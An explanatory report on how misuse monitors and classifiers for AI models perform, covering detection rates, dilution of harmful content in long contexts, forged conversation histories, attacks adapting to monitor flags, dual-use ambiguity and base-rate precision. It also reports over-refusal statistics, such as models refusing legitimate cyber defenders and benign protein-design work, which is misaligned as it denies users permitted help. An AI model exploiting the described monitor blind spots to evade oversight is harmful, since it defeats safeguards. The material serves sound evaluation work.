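Single requests suit the language models better. Alfano and colleagues took 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests from Meta's CyberSecEval benchmark and kept the thresholds from the 5% setting:

| Monitor | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Partial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 78.7% | 5.73% | 0.867 |
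| Plain probe | 74.6% | 3.73% | 0.866 |
| Kimi K3 | 75.5% | 2.93% | 0.877 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 76.7% | 3.33% | 0.889 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 2.27% | 0.893 |

Iris caught a few more harmful requests than Kimi K3 but stopped about twice as many harmless ones. All three language models had a higher partial AUC than Iris, though Kimi K3's lead is too small to mean much. Iris and the plain probe scored about the same, as expected on prompts with no earlier conversation to remember. DeepSeek came last in the main test but first on these single prompts, so ranking monitors on single prompts is little help in predicting how they will do on agent sessions.

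Iris also caught most of a set of successful attacks on Beam. The security company Gray Swan had recorded 1,282 successes in 15,507 attempts, a rate of 8.27%. Iris flagged 1,195 of those successes by the end of the answer, most of them before the answer began. Blocking those attacks would have reduced the success rate to 0.56%. Iris still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 forbidden tasks. However, Iris wasn't running during the attacks, and the attacker could presumably have done better by adapting to its flags, as the automated attacker did against TurnGate.

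### Detection gets worse as the session grows

All the monitors, both probes and language models, found harm less reliably when more text came before it. Alfano and colleagues tested this by grouping about 38,000 chunks from generated sessions by the number of tokens that preceded them. Iris had the highest score in every group. Only 29 sessions reached 128,000 tokens, so the estimate at that length is imprecise. Late chunks may also be harder to classify for reasons other than length, such as later steps depending more on earlier ones.

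A test that adds harmless text to the same harmful material avoids this second problem. In *Classifier Context Rot*, a 2026 study of language models that monitor coding agents for misbehavior, leading models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when those actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

Probes can fail even more completely. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on short prompts, then tested them on prompts close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. They made the long prompts by surrounding short requests with ordinary computer code. The harmful requests in the long prompts were not the same ones as in the short test, so small differences between the first two columns mean little:

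| Monitor | Harmful short prompts missed | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest-score probe (MultiMax) | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
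| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores across all tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 10 each, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average is 1.75, so a threshold of zero would catch the request. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is about −1, and the probe misses it. The attention probe can give more weight to suspicious tokens, but its training prompts were short, so it never had to learn to do this among a million other tokens.

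Using the highest score solves the dilution problem but causes false alarms. The MultiMax probe in the table missed almost nothing in long prompts but flagged 7.76% of the harmless ones, and a version with more scoring units flagged 82%. The rolling-window probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for their further experiments, takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of those averages. This reduces the effect of a single odd token, while a short harmful request still stands out.

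Training on long prompts also fixed the attention probe, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The rolling-window probe does nearly as well without that cost, at least when the harm is confined to one short stretch of text. The test used single long prompts, so it doesn't show how such a probe would handle harm that builds up over an agent's steps.

Kramár and colleagues also tested shorter conversations that turned malicious over several turns, and the rolling-window probe did much worse on these. It missed 26% of the harmful conversations and flagged 11% of similar ones that stayed harmless. The prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% of the harmful conversations but flagged 20% of the harmless ones. Judging from the percentages, the test included only about 61 harmless conversations, so the two monitors' false alarms differ by only five conversations.

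For short harmless prompts, topic affected the false-alarm rate more than length did. The rolling-window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.71% of harmless prompts about cybersecurity. This gap is partly deliberate, because Kramár and colleagues considered occasional false alarms on harmless security questions acceptable. When setting the threshold, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security question.

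## Why are some dual-use requests so hard to classify?

A monitor can misjudge a dual-use request because it reacts to the wrong cue, such as an alarming word or a dangerous topic. Better training data can correct much of this. A monitor can also fail because the conversation lacks the fact needed to classify the request, or because experts with the same facts disagree about how to classify it. Test sets often leave out the cases that experts dispute, which makes published error rates misleadingly low.

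### Defenders and attackers use the same words

A security worker who finds malware on a server might ask an AI model, "How does this persistence mechanism work?" A persistence mechanism lets malware survive a restart, so the answer helps the worker remove it. Somebody writing malware could ask the question in the same words.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate cyber defenders, using 2,390 single-message requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, so every refusal was a mistake. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, including 30.5% of those that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" and 11.2% of the rest.

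Campbell and colleagues searched the models' answers for typical refusal phrases and also counted vague answers that avoided useful detail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%, though these models are now old. These figures describe the models' own refusals, not flags from a separate monitor, but a monitor has to judge the same wording and can make the same mistake.

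Campbell and colleagues call this vocabulary the main predictor of refusal, but their own numbers suggest otherwise. If p is the share of requests that contained one of the words, then

30.5% × p + 11.2% × (1 − p) = 12.2%, so p ≈ 5%

That is about 120 requests, which account for about 36 of the 291 refusals, so roughly seven in eight refusals followed requests without any of the listed words. The comparison isn't controlled either, because students who wrote "exploit" may also have been asking for riskier help.

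The models seem to have reacted to a request's broader resemblance to attacks. A classifier that used numerical representations of each request's overall meaning predicted the refusals well (AUC 0.827), while one that used only the presence of an alarming word or a statement of authorization did little better than chance (0.572). The models also refused many requests with an obvious defensive purpose, including 43.8% of those about system hardening (making a system harder to break into), though they refused none about reading log files.

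The models refused requests more often when users said the work was authorized, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team. They refused 21.8% of these requests, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers rewrote refused requests to remove the statement, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, because a model that refuses a request once may answer it on a second try. The highest rate in the study, 50.0% for requests with both an alarming word and a statement of authorization, is based on only about ten requests, judging by the percentages.

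Newer systems differ in how they treat such statements. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) added one of four explanations to cybersecurity requests: a lab assignment, a job on a security team, a penetration test (an authorized attempt to break into a client's system) or a test of AI models. This study comes closer to testing monitors, because 99.5% of the seven closed models' refusals in the main experiment came from the providers' filters and automatic switches to weaker models.

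Three of the five systems that received the explanations hardly changed. Claude Opus 5.5 became stricter, answering 53.4% of safe requests without an explanation and between 37.0% and 50.7% with one. GPT-5.6 Terra became more lenient, refusing 54.5% of risky requests without an explanation and between 20.8% and 50.6% with one. The test used only 50 tasks, so the smaller changes may be noise. Both reactions have drawbacks, since accepting explanations helps liars and treating them as suspicious penalises honest users for explaining themselves.

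### A dangerous topic with a harmless purpose

A teacher preparing a lesson on how to spot phishing emails shares a topic with a criminal who wants to write one. If every training example about phishing is harmful and the harmless examples are about other things, a monitor can score perfectly in training just by recognising the topic.

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) produced this error in an experiment. They gave AI agents a web address and a task that involved reading the page, then trained probes to flag harmful requests before the agents opened the page. For harmless examples, they used the same requests with the dangerous topic and the harmful action replaced by neutral phrases. The probes seemed to work very well on these examples, with AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99 across six models.

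The researchers then had GPT-4o write 296 harmless requests on the original topics. The requests had protective or educational aims, or asked for help checking facts or countering harmful messages. The probes flagged 91–100% of them, depending on the model.

Raising the threshold couldn't fix this. With the false-positive rate held at 5%, the original probes caught only 19–86% of harmful requests. Probes retrained with the topic-matched examples caught 98.4–100%, and so did a simple classifier that looked only at short sequences of characters in the request.

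The good result from such a crude classifier means that the harmful and harmless requests were worded differently. Some of that difference is legitimate, since a request to recognise a scam reads differently from a request to write one. But GPT-4o wrote all the harmless examples, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise its style. The requests also followed fixed templates, and real users' requests will vary much more.

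The agents had less trouble with these requests than the probes did. Six of the seven opened the page for at least 99.7% of the topic-matched harmless requests, though they also opened it for many harmful ones. Replacing only the requested action in the harmful requests shifted the rate at which agents opened the page by 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for replacing only the topic. So most of these requests weren't ambiguous. The probes failed because their first training set didn't require them to distinguish a request's topic from its purpose.

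### Purposes that the conversation doesn't reveal

Some harmless work requires the same steps as harmful work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on components of snake venom that cause a sharp drop in blood pressure.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five real biology cases in which the company couldn't establish what the user wanted. In one, its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The project would have altered the virus to study how it spreads and escapes the immune system. Such research can lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic was worried partly because the work would take place at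 the user's employer, a military research institute.

In another case, the classifier let Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for a user in about an hour. The application was on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and proposed to find genes whose removal weakens the virus. According to Anthropic, the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or enhance what those genes do.

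Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mostly with medical aims such as new painkillers. The classifier rarely intervened because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, not to judge experts working on new compounds. Letting these requests through was therefore not a classifier error under the written policy, even though the work troubled Anthropic enough to publish an account of it.

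The people in all five cases are working scientists, and Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable dual-use potential.

Outsiders can't check these judgments, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries and many scientific details. It also chose the cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Some of its evidence is also ambiguous. The users had bypassed regional restrictions and concealed their identities, but a scientist in a blocked region has to bypass the restrictions to use Claude even for harmless work.

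The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed that they were doing basic or defensive research. A user in that position could answer every question about their work truthfully and still mislead the monitor.

The same problem occurs outside biology. Anthropic found a company that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps while telling customers that everyone was human. The instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service. Even a monitor with the whole conversation couldn't have detected the deception, because the company made the false claim in its advertising.

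### People disagree about the right label

People may disagree about how to label a request even when they have all the relevant facts. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much context changes people's judgments by pairing queries that look harmful with contexts written to be safe or unsafe. A question about how to pick a lock, for instance, is harmless in a class for locksmiths. Context had a large and statistically significant effect on people's judgments (p < 0.0001).

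Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench*, a summary of the released data, reports that the dataset has 450 queries, each with one safe and one unsafe context, and that about 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations. Seven older models agreed with the majority judgment on 78–89% of the combinations. Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches in the safe contexts, particularly among commercial models, which suggests that those models gave too little weight to information that made a query acceptable.

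The people in this study could take the context as true. A monitor usually has only the user's word for it, and experts who judge real requests don't always accept the user's word. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) includes a question posted on a public security forum by someone who was testing a password-guessing program on their own website. The site limited how often one address could try to log in, and the person asked whether the program could fake its address, or how else to test an attack from many sources. Three cybersecurity experts agreed that a model should refuse.

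Experts agree less often when they have to judge how close an answer would bring an attacker to a working attack. Saebo and colleagues studied requests for a proof of concept, a small demonstration that a software flaw is real. Developers use one to confirm a bug and test their fix. For one flaw in the programming language PHP, a proof of concept only crashes the program, while a published exploit gives the attacker remote control of the server. For other flaws, the proof of concept already does most of what an attacker needs.

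Three experts scored 430 such requests from 1 (the answer would only show that the flaw is reachable) to 4 (the answer would itself be a working attack, or nearly so). The researchers treated scores of 1 and 2 as safe and 3 and 4 as risky. Pairs of experts gave the same score in 52.5% of comparisons and agreed on whether the request was safe or risky in 82.4%.

If 17.6% of pairs disagree, the three experts still split on about 26% of requests (17.6% ÷ (2/3)), because two of the three pairs disagree in every two-to-one split. One of the three experts is in the minority each time, so the average expert disagrees with the majority label on about 9% of requests. A monitor that judged exactly as well as one of these experts would have the same error rate. An expert from outside the panel would probably do worse, because the majority label would not include their vote.

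The scores track something measurable, so the disagreement isn't just about taste. Saebo and colleagues gave the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash working proofs of concept and asked it to turn them into full exploits. For flaws with a score of 4, it succeeded in 26 of 27 cases, compared with 15 of 27 without the proof of concept. Current safeguards mostly don't follow this scale. Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept, whatever its score, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the lower-risk requests but only 75.8% of the higher-risk ones.

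Disagreement is also common when people judge requests that a classifier finds difficult. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, selected general safety prompts to which a classifier gave a 35–65% chance of being harmful, and had people label them again. On the prompts that more than one person labelled, agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

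κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each call half the prompts harmful would agree on half of them by chance, so a kappa of 0.55 would mean they agreed on 77.5% of the prompts.

The new labels matched the original WildGuardMix labels for only 72% of the prompts. A monitor that reproduced the new labels perfectly would appear wrong on the other 28% if scored against the old ones. The mismatch would be smaller across the whole dataset, since Ferrao and colleagues deliberately picked its hardest prompts. Sandoval and Topcu measured their correction for guard models on WildGuardMix and one other dataset.

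People can agree much more closely when they grade an answer on a precise scale. In *BioDisclose* (2026), which tests whether models reveal restricted biomedical information, annotators used four levels of disclosure and reached a kappa of 0.932. They could see what the model had disclosed and didn't have to guess what the user would do with it. An automated grader still made its most consequential errors between neighbouring levels, where an answer may be full of advanced terms without bringing anyone closer to the restricted goal. A monitor could misjudge a virology student's reading notes for the same reason.

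### Leaving out disputed cases flatters the scores

Researchers who want reliable labels often keep only the items on which experts agree. This is reasonable when each item needs a single label, but it removes the requests that a monitor is most likely to misclassify.

Suppose a test has 800 clear requests and 200 boundary cases, and a monitor misclassifies 2% of the clear requests and 30% of the boundary cases. It makes 16 + 60 = 76 errors, an error rate of 7.6%. If a researcher drops the boundary cases from the test, the error rate falls to 2%, although the monitor hasn't changed and users will still send both kinds of request.

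Yang and colleagues started with 300 candidate requests and kept 150. Three experts reviewed each request independently, then discussed their disagreements, and only requests that all three accepted were kept. This excluded the cases they couldn't resolve, though some of the other rejected requests may have failed for different reasons, such as depending on missing information. The researchers kept 50 requests that the experts agreed were ambiguous, and the results for these show what a test of clear cases would have missed.

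In one experiment, researchers inserted a forged history in which the model had already refused the same request twice. Eight models still fully answered 397 of 400 clearly benign requests. On ambiguous requests, the share of full answers fell from 75.3% to 57.8% with the forged refusals and rose to 81.0% with a forged history of acceptance. If the researchers had tested only benign requests, they would have concluded that the history of refusals hardly mattered.

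Some tests instead keep every item and force a label onto it, as the test of the Iris Cyber Probe did for nearly all its passages. A monitor is then counted as wrong when its label matches that of a reasonable minority of experts. Reporting results separately for clear and disputed requests would avoid both distortions. *CyberDualEval* goes some way towards this by reporting results with the line between safe and risky drawn in several places.

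### What more conversation and clearer rules can resolve

More conversation can help when users have left out information they could easily supply. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who had harmless aims but opened with a question that looked harmful. One asked how to impersonate a celebrity on social media, then explained that it was for a marketing course. The researchers listed the harmless information each user needed and measured how much of it 14 models provided.

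The models' first answers covered 10.5–37.6% of what the users needed. When users clarified their aims during a conversation, the models covered 37.0–75.2%. Longer conversations give a model more chances to help, so the better comparison is with conversations in which users only complained, rephrased or made small talk. GPT-5.4, for example, covered 65.4% with clarification and 42.8% without.

Clarification also made the worst answer in a conversation more harmful on average, though the increase varied widely between models. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score rose from 1.5 to 2.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 1.5 to 3.9 for Qwen3-Next, just short of the level the researchers count as harmful. All the simulated users were honest, but an attacker could send the same clarifications. The extra conversation is most useful when it changes the task itself, such as from setting up a fake account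 to analysing how a celebrity writes. It also helps identify harmful tasks that users split over several messages.

However, more text doesn't always provide more information about the user's purpose. Yang and colleagues showed this in another test, using two kinds of forged history that revealed nothing new about that purpose. The model fully answered 108 of 160 ambiguous requests after a history in which it had helped with an unrelated password reset, compared with 67 of 160 after forged refusals.

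Clearer rules can resolve cases where the provider hasn't decided how to treat a type of request, or hasn't trained the monitor to follow its decision. Most errors over vocabulary and topic are of this kind, since a provider can write down that explaining malware to defenders is allowed and train the monitor on examples. Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by 85% this way. It rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. Part of the cut came from a change in what Anthropic chose to block, because at launch it had intentionally blocked almost all biology, including everyday questions about lab results and symptoms.

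Rules can't settle every disagreement over labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes three kinds of disagreement among language models that label data. In an operational failure, the labeller does the wrong task, such as rating the prompt when the instructions ask about the answer. Policy ambiguity arises when the rules don't cover a case, such as an answer that withholds the information but explains how to search for it. Value pluralism covers differences of opinion, for example over whether factual information about sex is safe. Better instructions can fix the first two. A rule can dictate the label in the third case, but the difference of opinion remains. Labellers can also disagree about technical facts when the rules are precise. The experts in *CyberDualEval*, for example, had detailed guidelines and still often disagreed about which side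 of the boundary a request fell on.

Neither remedy works when a legitimate researcher and an attacker would hold the same conversation. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't both permit the beneficial work and prevent the harm in such areas without evidence from outside the conversation, such as verified access. A provider can still write a rule for these requests. Claude Fable 5, for example, continues to pass questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Such a rule makes the monitor's verdicts more predictable. Because the policy now forbids the stronger model from answering, turning away a vaccine developer no longer counts as over-refusal, but the developer still goes without that model's help.

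## What do the reported error rates mean for real users?

Even if a monitor wrongly stops only one in 2,000 harmless exchanges, five of every six exchanges it stops could be harmless, because misuse may be much rarer than these errors. The average error rate also hides large differences between users. Most people may never see a false alarm, while a virologist or a penetration tester may get one every day.

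### Precision when misuse is rare

If 100 of a million exchanges were harmful, a monitor with 90% recall and a 0.05% false-positive rate would flag 90 of them and about 500 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision would be 90/590, or about 15%. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it would wrongly flag about 50,000 exchanges, and its precision would fall to about 0.2%.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour, uses the general formula. If π is the prevalence (the share of all exchanges that are harmful), r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

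precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For an illustrative monitor with a recall of 90%, this gives:

| Prevalence | Precision at a 5% false-positive rate | Precision at a 0.05% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 15.4% | 94.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 64.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 15.3% |

The monitor and its AUC are the same in every row. The top row corresponds to a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, where even the 5% version looks excellent. Pramod and colleagues point out that a benchmark's designers choose the prevalence of harmful items and set it far above the level in live traffic.

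Anthropic tested a classifier for nuclear weapons questions, built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, on hundreds of synthetic prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, about 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful (3.8% ÷ 5.2%). If there were 300 prompts, about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier with a true false-positive rate of 3.7% would make no errors on 80 harmless prompts about one time in twenty.

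Larger tests also can't rule out many false alarms. GLM wrongly flagged none of the 3,217 coding sessions that Alfano and colleagues used, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate was 0.12%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 1,200 of every million sessions.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper about predicting violent crime, shows how selective a classifier must be for at least half of its flags to be right. Setting precision to one half in the formula gives r/f = (1 − π)/π. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the monitor has to flag harmful exchanges at 9,999 times the rate of harmless ones. With a recall of 90%, that allows about one false alarm per 11,000 harmless exchanges. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor is this selective would require testing it on about 33,000 harmless exchanges without a single false alarm.

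Measured results show the same drop. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with a respectable AUC of 0.879. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was set for 80% recall, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard.

A high false-positive rate is less of a problem for the second stage of a cascade. Suppose a topic filter passes on 10,000 of the million exchanges, including 95 of the 100 harmful ones. About 1% of the exchanges reaching the second stage are then harmful, compared with 0.01% of the original million. Even with a false-positive rate of 5%, the second stage would wrongly flag only about 495 exchanges. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) similarly recommends that fraud defences check interactions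 only at high-value decision points. However, the exchanges left after filtering are the ones the second stage is most likely to misclassify, so a false-positive rate measured on ordinary chat won't apply to them.

### Flag rates and misses

Providers usually publish the share of traffic that their monitors flag or refuse, such as Anthropic's 0.05% of queries. Suppose a monitor flags 500 exchanges in a million. The false-positive rate is about 0.04% if 90 of those are harmful, but about 0.005% if 450 are. Someone has to review the flagged exchanges to find out how many are harmful.

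When misuse is very rare, the flag rate and the false-positive rate are nearly equal, because almost every flag is wrong. But even if a provider assumes that misuse is rare, a low flag rate isn't evidence that its monitor catches misuse, since a monitor that never flags anything has a flag rate of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models used to find defects in the work of customer-facing agents, makes the same point about a judge that reported no defects in one set of conversations, a result that puts no limit on the true defect rate.

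Reported rates also depend on whether they count sessions or messages. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic said at launch that Claude Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. If each session had 20 messages and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to 0.26% of messages. Anyone who compared one monitor's session rate with the message rate of an equally strict monitor would think the first was about twenty times stricter.

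Ranking systems by refusal rate can also be misleading. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts in matched sets of three, which described the same task for a benign target, a borderline one and a dual-use one. It measured how well each model told these apart using Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. A model that refuses everything has a J of zero, since both rates are 100%. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the dual-use prompts.

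Misses are much harder to count than wrong flags. In the illustrative million exchanges, the monitor misses 10 harmful ones among more than 999,000 unflagged exchanges. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would most likely find none. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) estimates that 100 known violations are enough to measure a recall of about 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer would have to read about a million random exchanges to find 100 harmful ones. Providers therefore measure recall on test sets assembled for the purpose, as OpenAI does.

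Using a second classifier to do the reading creates its own problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that when violations are rare, the labelling model's false positives affect the estimate far more than its misses do. A labeller with the error rates in the illustration would flag 590 exchanges in a million, although only 100 are harmful. The standard correction is

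estimated prevalence = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

With f at exactly 0.05%, this gives the right answer of 100 in a million. If the provider measures f as 0.055% instead, the estimate falls to about 44 in a million, and at 0.06% it is negative.

Totals for banned accounts don't help much either. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but it can ban accounts for breaking any of its terms, including its limits on where people may use Claude.

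Providers seldom publish what human reviewers find in flagged traffic, but Anthropic's findings are an exception. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, because of a mistake, Anthropic's blocking classifiers didn't run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months. The company later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent there, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of the conversations they read were potentially dual-use.

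The precision of this search depends on what counts as a correct flag. A staff member who asks for dangerous biology as a test isn't misusing the model, but the request is a good reason to flag the transcript. If only real misuse counts, none of the 62 flags was clearly correct. There may also have been misuse in the transcripts that Sonnet 5 didn't flag, and transcripts from roughly 50,000 contractors doing paid work are a poor guide to how the public uses AI models.

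### Repeated chances to be wrong

A false-positive rate of 0.1% per message sounds negligible. But if errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag in 50 messages is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

A monitor that checks each action against several rules has the same problem within a single step. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tests models on 23 rules and therefore reports the share of harmless actions that trigger at least one rule. If each rule had a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that share could range from 0.1%, if the false positives all fell on the same actions, to 2.3%, if they occurred independently.

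Errors within a real conversation are correlated. Someone who asks one question about a virus will probably ask another, and a monitor that misjudged the first may misjudge the rest for the same reason. A monitor that reads the history also rechecks the same alarming passage at every turn. Anthropic says its checks for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback.

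If 1,000 users each send 50 harmless messages, an error rate of 0.1% per message produces about 50 wrong flags. If the errors were independent, they would slightly annoy about 49 users, nearly all of them flagged only once. If the errors clustered completely, one user would have all 50 messages flagged and would find the service useless. The published rate would be the same in both cases.

A user has reported something close to the second case. In The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Mike Famulare of the Institute for Disease Modeling describes being switched to a weaker model on the first turn of essentially every session, including one where he had typed only "hello!". This is a single bug report, and its cause is unclear.

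Errors can also cluster in time. Anthropic's nuclear classifier had a clean result on synthetic prompts, but later wrongly flagged real conversations about events in the Middle East. Anthropic found that these conversations looked harmless once another system summarised several flagged conversations together. A news story can prompt many people to ask similar questions in the same week, so a false-positive rate measured in a quiet month may be far too low.

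### Who gets the false alarms

Suppose that specialists in biology and cybersecurity account for 1% of the million exchanges but get 80% of the 500 wrong flags. The monitor then wrongly stops 400 of their 10,000 exchanges, or 4%. Everyone else gets 100 wrong flags in 990,000 exchanges, or about 0.01%. The overall false-positive rate of 0.05% understates the rate for specialists and overstates it for everyone else.

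A 4% error rate is a serious obstacle to automated research. Weidener and colleagues note that a refusal at any step of a protein-design pipeline ends the whole run. If a pipeline has ten steps and errors are independent, about a third of harmless runs would fail (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%).

Their results suggest that 4% may be optimistic for some fields. The strictest model refused 94.6% of the prompts. A third of the prompts were benign and concerned human proteins with no biosecurity flags. Even if the model refused every borderline or dual-use prompt, it must also have refused at least 84% of the benign ones. The odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for models reached through Anthropic's service. These figures include refusals by the models themselves, and they date from May 2026, before Claude Fable 5.

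The evidence on cybersecurity is mostly anecdotal. SC Media quotes an IBM security researcher who said that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to the field, including a request to read a blog post. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while it calibrated its classifiers.

Setting thresholds on general chat can cause a classifier to refuse many harmless requests in a specialist field without anyone noticing. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that each classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat. If one WildChat conversation in 1,000 were about virology, a classifier that refused all of them and nothing else would meet that target exactly. The provider would need a separate sample of harmless scientific work to discover the error.

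Some concentration would remain even with a very good monitor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out an identity, published by Chouldechova in 2017, that holds within any group of users:

f = π/(1 − π) × (1 − precision)/precision × r

Suppose one specialist exchange in 1,000 is harmful, compared with one in 100,000 from everyone else. A monitor with 90% recall and 15% precision in both groups would then have a false-positive rate of about 0.5% for specialists and 0.005% for others. The provider could even out these rates by raising the threshold for specialists, but the monitor would then miss more misuse in the fields where misuse is most dangerous.

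### Choosing a threshold by cost

Irregular argues that any policy on dual-use requests will produce both kinds of error, so a provider should weigh them explicitly. The calculation is simple if the provider can put a number on each. Let c be the cost of a wrong flag, m the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a particular exchange is harmful. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Then

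expected cost of flagging = (1 − p) × c

expected cost of not flagging = p × m

Flagging is cheaper when p × m > (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to

p > c / (c + m)

If a wrong flag costs $10 of a researcher's time and missing a harmful exchange costs $10,000, the provider should flag any exchange with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful (10/10,010), even though most flags would then be wrong. Low precision alone is therefore poor evidence that a monitor is too strict.

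The rule applies to each additional flag. Suppose that lowering the threshold of the illustrative monitor raises its recall from 90% to 95% and its false-positive rate from 0.05% to 5%. The monitor then catches 5 more harmful exchanges, which saves $50,000, but wrongly flags about 49,500 more harmless ones, which costs $495,000. The change isn't worth it, although the monitor as a whole still saves more than it costs.

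The same method can compare two systems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. If those rates held for a million biology requests, 100 of them harmful, Astra would stop about 17 more harmful requests than Sol and refuse about 37,000 more harmless ones. The change would be worthwhile only if missing a harmful request is at least 2,200 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If 1% of requests were harmful, a ratio of about 22 would be enough.

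The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about one in 100 exchanges scored 0.01 is harmful. Monitor scores usually aren't calibrated. Alfano and colleagues gave harmful and harmless passages equal total weight in training, as if half of all traffic were harmful. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated for that mix, they would be far too high for real use. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 when prevalence is 50%. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, the odds become 9 × 1/9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. Under the $10 and $10,000 costs, the provider should let that exchange through. Alfano and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing thresholds from measured false-positive rates. Calibration also has to hold for each group of users, and it can fail when the news changes what people ask.

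The costs are harder to estimate than the probabilities. Suppose a successful biological attack would cost $1 trillion and a wrong flag costs $10. If one miss in a million leads to such an attack, a miss costs $1 million on average and the threshold is 0.001%. If it is one miss in a billion, a miss costs $1,000 and the threshold is about 1%. Experts could reasonably disagree by more than this factor of a thousand about how often a miss leads to an attack, because that depends on how many further steps the attacker needs and whether the same help is available elsewhere.

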